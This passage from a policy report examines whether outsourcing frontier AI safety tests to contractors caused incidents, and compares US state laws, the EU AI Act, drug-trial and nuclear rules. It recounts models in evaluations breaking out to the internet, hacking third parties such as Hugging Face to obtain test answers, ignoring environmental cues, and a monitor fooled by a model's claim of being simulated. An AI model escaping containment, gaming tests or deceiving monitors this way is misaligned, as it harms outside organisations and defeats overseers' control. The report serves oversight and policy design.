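Anthropic's experience somewhat supports the idea that outsourcing was to blame. Its scan of 481 million transcripts covered a lot of other work, yet every serious case came from one contractor's tests. The division of work also helps explain the mistake, because Anthropic wrote a prompt about a network that Irregular ran, and neither company made sure the prompt was true. A single team might have noticed that the prompt didn't match the network.

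The four incidents all involved the same kind of misconfiguration at the same supplier, so they are much weaker evidence against outsourcing than four unrelated failures would be. Other outside evaluators may have done better. METR said at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties.

In-house testing also failed, and on a larger scale. The attack on Hugging Face in July began during an internal evaluation on OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They used it to get online and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. Another company had made the flawed software, so even an internal test can depend on a supplier, but OpenAI was running the environment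 itself.

When Anthropic checked its recent in-house evaluations, it also found several misconfigured environments that its models had exploited. None of these cases led to a break-in at another organisation.

How quickly testing failures were detected seems to have depended more on monitoring than on who employed the testers. The UK's AI Security Institute began an evaluation on 25 July in which it deliberately gave models internet access. Some models, including one from OpenAI, took actions on the open internet that the institute had not authorised. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

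OpenAI took a week to detect the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*, while Anthropic and Irregular took about three months to find the April break-in. These are only a few cases, and they differ in important ways. The Hugging Face attack was large enough for the company's own security team to detect and stop it, while the Irregular break-ins were rare events buried in thousands of normal runs.

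The developers were also responsible for how their models behaved. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It revised that view in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with different evidence and studying the models' internal activity. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

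The harm occurred through a contractor's environment, but one of Anthropic's own training decisions probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried it most. One version's training included early exercises that taught the model to accept failure when something legitimately blocked a task. Anthropic chose the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

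Similarly, Irregular ran the test in which Meta's model broke into another company, but the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own safeguards. The office asked how Meta contained the model and how it authorises tests with reduced protections. A developer can pay someone else to run a test, but it still decides which model to hand over and which safeguards to remove.

Outsourcing therefore made this mistake easier to make, but the evidence does not show that in-house tests are safer overall. Showing that would require comparing failure rates for similar tests run in-house and by contractors. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack does not include a comparable rate.

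### What a map of responsibilities would add

An in-house share would have given almost no warning of these failures. Suppose five of the invented developer's 150 external evaluators ran tests like Irregular's. Their 9,000 hours a year would be 0.7% of its safety work, counting half of the mixed hours as safety work. Bringing those tests in-house would raise the in-house share of safety work only from 26.7% to 27.3%. OpenAI's internal evaluation would have counted as in-house under the employer, direction and place tests.

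A list of the tasks that keep a test safe, with the organisation responsible for each, would have been more useful. The table gives such a list for Anthropic's tests at Irregular, based on what the two companies have since disclosed.

| Task | Who was responsible | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the models' safeguards | Anthropic | The closed network became the main protection |
| Choosing the fictional company's name | Irregular | It matched a real website |
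| Keeping the network closed | Irregular | It was open to the internet |
| Setting limits in the prompt | Anthropic | The prompt did not limit where models could search |
| Checking the connection before the test | Either could have done it | Neither found the open connection |
| Reading transcripts and network logs | Either could have done it | Neither reviewed them thoroughly enough |
| Notifying the victims | Anthropic, for the incidents it found | It could not do so until it found the break-ins |

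Filling in the middle column before the first run would probably have shown a manager that nobody was clearly responsible for checking the connection or reading the logs. The work register described earlier would not have shown this, because it records only who directed a piece of work as a whole. For high-risk tests, it should also record who has to check each protection, who can read each log and who can stop a run.

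A map like this would have shown no obvious gap in OpenAI's internal evaluation, because it would have listed OpenAI beside nearly every task. It also could not have revealed an unknown flaw in the software.

People with access to the logs may still miss a problem in them. Irregular points out that ordinary security tools flag much of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test, because it looks suspicious. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

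Anthropic has since asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow certain rules. They should keep hacking tests offline by default and verify this before every evaluation. Prompts should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment that might be false. Evaluators should also monitor each run live, and the monitor should end the run and alert a person if the model exceeds its limits. The published rules do not specify whether that person works for the evaluator or for Anthropic.

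## Which legal duties follow the work to contractors

Anthropic's new rules for outside testers are supplier terms that the company can change. By late 2026, three US states and the European Union had adopted safety laws for frontier developers. These laws place nearly all their duties on the developer, so a contractor's obligations depend mostly on its contract.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced its text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, becoming the first state to require independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The New York and Illinois acts both take effect on 1 January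 2027.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (roughly, severe risks that could spread widely), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice sets out how to do this. The research centre CSET notes that the Code is voluntary, so its commitments apply only to companies that sign it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but Article 55 would still apply to any Meta model that qualified.

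The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the EU rules. The wording of the Code comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
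|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the duty? | Whoever "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | The same | Whoever "trains, or initiates the training of" one | The model's provider; for the Code, its "Signatories" |
| Must the developer use outside evaluators, or disclose their role? | Disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" | Disclose, in the same words | Disclose, in the same words, and from 2028 "annually retain a third party" as auditor | Use them, with two exceptions, and report on them to the AI Office |
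| Must it report an incident at a supplier? | Yes, if it is a "critical safety incident" involving the developer's model; 15 days | Yes, on the same condition; 72 hours | Yes, on the same condition; 72 hours | Yes, if it is serious and the model led to it "directly or indirectly"; 2 to 15 days |
| Can an auditor or regulator reach the supplier's records? | No express power | No express power, but the regulator can add reporting rules | The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", with no mention of suppliers' records | The AI Office can ask the provider for information, and evaluators can report to it directly |
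| Does whistleblower protection cover contractors? | Not expressly; it covers "an employee responsible for" the relevant risks | The act has no such protection, but the state's general labour law covers some contractors | Not expressly, but employees of suppliers may have some protection | Yes, under the EU Whistleblower Directive |

### Who holds the duty

A data vendor or external evaluator has no duties of its own under the state laws unless it also trains a frontier model. If a developer paid another firm to carry out a whole training run, both might have duties under those laws, because the firm trained the model and the developer initiated the training. Under the AI Act, a company also cannot escape its duties by outsourcing development, because the definition of a provider includes a company that has someone else develop a model and markets it under its own name.

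Many of the state duties, including the disclosure about outside evaluators, apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. If an evaluator left a test network open, the developer probably couldn't use this clause to avoid reporting a critical incident, but it could still cite the clause in a dispute over who should pay for the damage.

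### Using outside evaluators

California and New York allow a developer to do all its own testing. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its use of outside assessors, and must report how far they were involved in assessing each new model. It could comply by reporting that it used none. A developer that did use outside assessors could name them without saying how many hours they worked or what they were allowed to see.

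The state laws don't treat giving a model to an evaluator as deploying it. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer would have to publish its report on a model by the time outside testing began.

Illinois's annual audit checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result and neither company can have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business such as Anthropic and Accenture's would disqualify an auditor.

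Only the EU Code requires outsiders to test models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions: the developer has already shown that the model is about as safe as another model, or it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. A developer that uses no outside evaluator has to justify this to the AI Office. The requirement was contentious, and Technology's Legal Edge reports discussions about removing it before the final version.

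After release, signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for comparably safe models applies here too. In most cases the developer can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of a risk report. But the Code's limit on delays covers tests of models on the market, so it probably wouldn't help an evaluator who examines a model the developer uses only internally.

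### Incidents at a supplier

All four sets of rules can cover an incident on a supplier's premises, because the duty to report depends on which model was involved. Whether the developer must report a particular incident depends much more on how serious it was.

The three states use almost the same definition of a critical safety incident. It includes a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means certain kinds of event, such as a cyberattack, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins during Irregular's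 tests would probably not have qualified, because no injuries were reported and there was no sign of damage on that scale.

The EU Code covers less extreme events. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Suppose a thief copies an unreleased model's weights from an evaluator's server but hasn't yet used them. The developer would probably have to tell the AI Office within five days of finding out, but wouldn't have to report the theft under the state laws.

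None of these deadlines starts when the supplier discovers the problem. If a supplier found a critical incident on 1 March and told the developer on 20 March, the developer would have until 23 March to report it in New York or Illinois and until 4 April in California. California's authorities might therefore learn of it 34 days after the supplier did, without any breach of SB 53. A developer could prevent most of this delay by requiring its suppliers to notify it within, say, 24 hours.

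The supplier could also report to the authorities itself. The three state laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and signatories to the Code must tell third parties about any direct reporting channels. But a supplier that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to delay reporting.

### Reaching the supplier's records

SB 53 relies on the developer's own reports and doesn't provide for an audit. New York's act doesn't require one either, although it allows the state's new AI office to consider additional reporting requirements. The office might be able to use this power to make developers collect information from their suppliers.

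Under Illinois's act, the auditor would see the developer's copies of contracts and invoices, and could see a vendor's task records if the developer held them or had a contractual right to them. The act doesn't require the vendor to hand over anything, but the auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make sure employees and "its contractors" carry them out. This would be difficult without some evidence from the contractors. Developers have until 2028 to put audit rights into their supplier contracts, and they should require the same rights over subcontractors.

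The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets but would make it harder for the auditor to compare the developer's records with a supplier's. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader could tell if the auditor had not seen supplier records.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a provider's model and request documents. Those requests go to the provider, not to every firm it hired. The Code lets outside evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources the developer gave them. The Code also requires signatories, not their suppliers, to keep incident records for at least five years, but the most useful network logs may be on a supplier's computers.

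### Whistleblowers who aren't employees

A contractor may be the first to notice that a test was unsafe or that a developer misreported its results. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers can't punish covered employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

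The hypothetical developer has 2,000 research employees, 200 of whom work on safety, and 9,150 outside workers. If all 200 safety employees qualified, SB 53's special protection would cover fewer than 2% of these 11,150 people. California's general whistleblower law would still protect other employees who reported a violation. A freelancer could argue in court that the vendor or developer had misclassified them, but would also have to show that their job included responsibility for critical risks, which few people who grade answers could do.

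The definition of "covered employee" doesn't specify who the employer must be. An external evaluator's staff are employees, and assessing such risks may be their whole job, so they could argue that the developer is forbidden to retaliate against them. The rest of the section suggests a narrower reading, since it requires the developer to post notices in its workplaces and run an internal process. Until a court decides, an evaluator would be unwise to rely on this protection.

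The EU Whistleblower Directive is much broader. Article 4 covers employees, self-employed people, volunteers and trainees, as well as anyone working under the supervision of "contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". They must have learned of the breach through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe that their report is true. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

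| Person who reports a breach | Special protection under SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who manages critical risks | Yes | Yes |
| Employee who maintains the payment system | No, but the general state law may apply | Yes |
| Self-employed freelancer who grades answers | No | Yes |
| External evaluator's employee | Unclear | Yes |
| Employee of a vendor's subcontractor | Probably not | Yes |

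The directive also treats the early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as retaliation, and it protects companies connected with the whistleblower. An evaluation company could therefore have a claim if a developer cancelled its contract early because one of the company's staff had reported a breach. The directive's main weakness for this industry is geographical, since a freelancer in Kenya who rates answers for an American developer may have no practical way to use the EU countries' laws that implement it.

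The Code's wording on retaliation is similarly broad, covering "any person" who gives the authorities information acquired through work for the signatory. But the Code lists non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture, so the directive gives firmer protection.

Illinois uses California's definition of a covered employee but also amended its general Whistleblower Act, which now bars employers from punishing an employee for disclosing, in good faith, "any violation" of the AI act. On its face, this would stop a vendor from dismissing an employee who reported the developer, although it wouldn't stop the developer from ending the vendor's contract. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's Labor Law does, and its definition of an employee includes some independent contractors, so a freelancer may be better protected in New York than in California.

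A broader definition would be easy to write. For example, a separate bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website counts as employees any "contractors, subcontractors, and unpaid advisors" who help to assess or manage critical risks. This definition would protect evaluators who refuse payment to stay independent. It would still leave out most data workers, because they don't help to assess or manage those risks.

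### The in-house share itself

None of these laws requires a developer to disclose how much of its work, or of its safety work, is done in-house. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement of who they are, where their offices are and who owns them, but not who their suppliers are. A privately held developer must name every owner with a stake of at least 5%, while a publicly traded one must name only those with at least 50%. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, so its statement won't have to name Amazon or Google, two suppliers that each own roughly a tenth of the company.

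The Code comes closest to requiring developers to disclose how they split work between staff and contractors. A signatory's report to the AI Office must describe the access and other resources it gave to its internal evaluation teams and to external evaluators. If the descriptions included hours, the AI Office could calculate the in-house share of those evaluations. It couldn't do the same for alignment research or data work, and the public would see at most a summary of the report.

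### What drug-trial rules would add

Companies that test new drugs also outsource much of the work. A trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, may hire a contract research organisation to choose doctors, monitor the trial or report side effects. Under US rules (21 CFR 312.52), the sponsor can transfer any or all of its obligations to that organisation, but only in writing.

If the sponsor transfers only some obligations, the document must describe each one. Any obligation not described stays with the sponsor. The research organisation must follow the regulations that apply to the obligations it takes on, including the duty to let Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors see and copy trial records. The FDA can act against it in the same way as against a sponsor.

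An AI developer could use the same kind of document for an outside hacking test. If the document makes the evaluator responsible for keeping the network offline, checking this before each run and storing the logs, but doesn't mention reading them, that job stays with the developer. In Irregular's tests, a default like this would have made Anthropic responsible for checking the connection and reading the transcripts, unless it had transferred those jobs.

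The rule could transfer only duties that already exist in law, though. US drug regulations list a sponsor's obligations in detail, but none of the state AI laws specifically requires isolating a test network or monitoring a test while it runs. A legislature or regulator would have to write those duties first. Otherwise, the document would be an ordinary contract that only the developer and the evaluator could enforce.

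A direct copy would also be too lenient on developers. A drug trial's sponsor can transfer all its obligations with one general statement, and a large AI developer might do the same to an evaluator with 20 employees. International guidance on drug trials, which the FDA has adopted, partly addresses this by keeping the sponsor ultimately responsible for the quality of the trial's data. An AI rule should go further by barring the transfer of some duties. The decision to remove a model's safeguards should be one of them, because the developer knows most about what the model can do.

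### What nuclear regulation would add

A written list is of little use unless someone at the developer can tell whether the contractor has done the work properly. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the company that holds a nuclear site's licence to be an "intelligent customer" for contracted work, with enough expertise of its own to know what work the site needs, specify it, supervise it and judge the result. The licence holder remains responsible for safety even when it hires a contractor.

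A standard licence condition also requires the company to maintain adequate staff and money, and to control organisational changes that could affect safety. Before outsourcing an engineering team, for example, it would have to consider whether the remaining staff could still oversee the work.

Such a rule would require an AI developer to keep a minimum level of expertise in-house, but not a minimum share of the work. If two of the invented developer's 50 in-house testers could design a biological weapons test and spot a flawed result, the developer might meet the standard for that subject even though outsiders ran every test. If none of them could, it would fail even if it brought a hundred more software testers in-house.

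A regulator could check this by picking a contracted test and asking to meet the employee who specified it. That person should be able to explain what result would have delayed the model's release and how the developer would have noticed a faulty test. The regulator could also ask what would happen if the supplier closed next month. These questions are useful largely because they are harder to answer with a form than the ones in the state laws.

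The Code already partly addresses this by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for managing risk at each level of the company and to provide suitable staff, money, information and computing. But those measures don't specifically require anyone at the developer to be able to judge a contractor's work.

### Objections

Cost is the most obvious objection, and it applies much more to the nuclear rule. Writing down who does what should take a few days per contract, but employing experts costs far more. One specialist in each of five subjects would cost $3 million a year at the $600,000 salary the invented developer pays. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company at the states' $500 million threshold, but 30% for one with $10 million.

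Existing rules make allowances for small developers. The state laws apply many duties only to large developers, and the Code lets smaller signatories give less detail and seek help from the AI Office. A small developer could meet the nuclear standard with part-time specialists, as long as the developer chose and directed them rather than leaving that to the firm doing the tests. Suppliers need similar allowances. If an evaluator took over a duty under New York's law, the maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation could bankrupt it.

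Money would not solve the shortage of experts, because few people understand both frontier models and a field such as virology, and many of them work for evaluators. If four developers each hired five specialists from a pool of 100 outside evaluators, the pool would shrink by a fifth. The developers would be better at buying evaluations but would have fewer independent organisations to buy them from. A regulator could limit the damage by phasing in the standard, starting with the most dangerous tests.

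The most serious objection to new duties is that they could discourage outside testing. If every outside test required a formal transfer of duties and opened both firms' records to inspection, a developer might decide to run the test itself. Evaluators who feared penalties might turn work down. Their refusals could weaken the Code's requirement to use outside evaluators, since the Code excuses a developer that can't find a suitable one after reasonable efforts.

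The safety duties should apply to every test, whoever runs it. A developer would then have to isolate the network and monitor the model in its own tests too, and could not escape these duties by avoiding outside evaluators. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation, which is a good reason to cover internal tests as well as external ones. Penalties for evaluators could depend on the firm's size and whether it acted in good faith.

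The drug-trial rule is the better one to adopt first. It costs little and needs no new experts, and developers could start using its written lists voluntarily before any legislature acted. The nuclear standard would probably do more for safety in the long run, but a regulator could apply it only if its staff knew enough about AI to judge the developer's experts.
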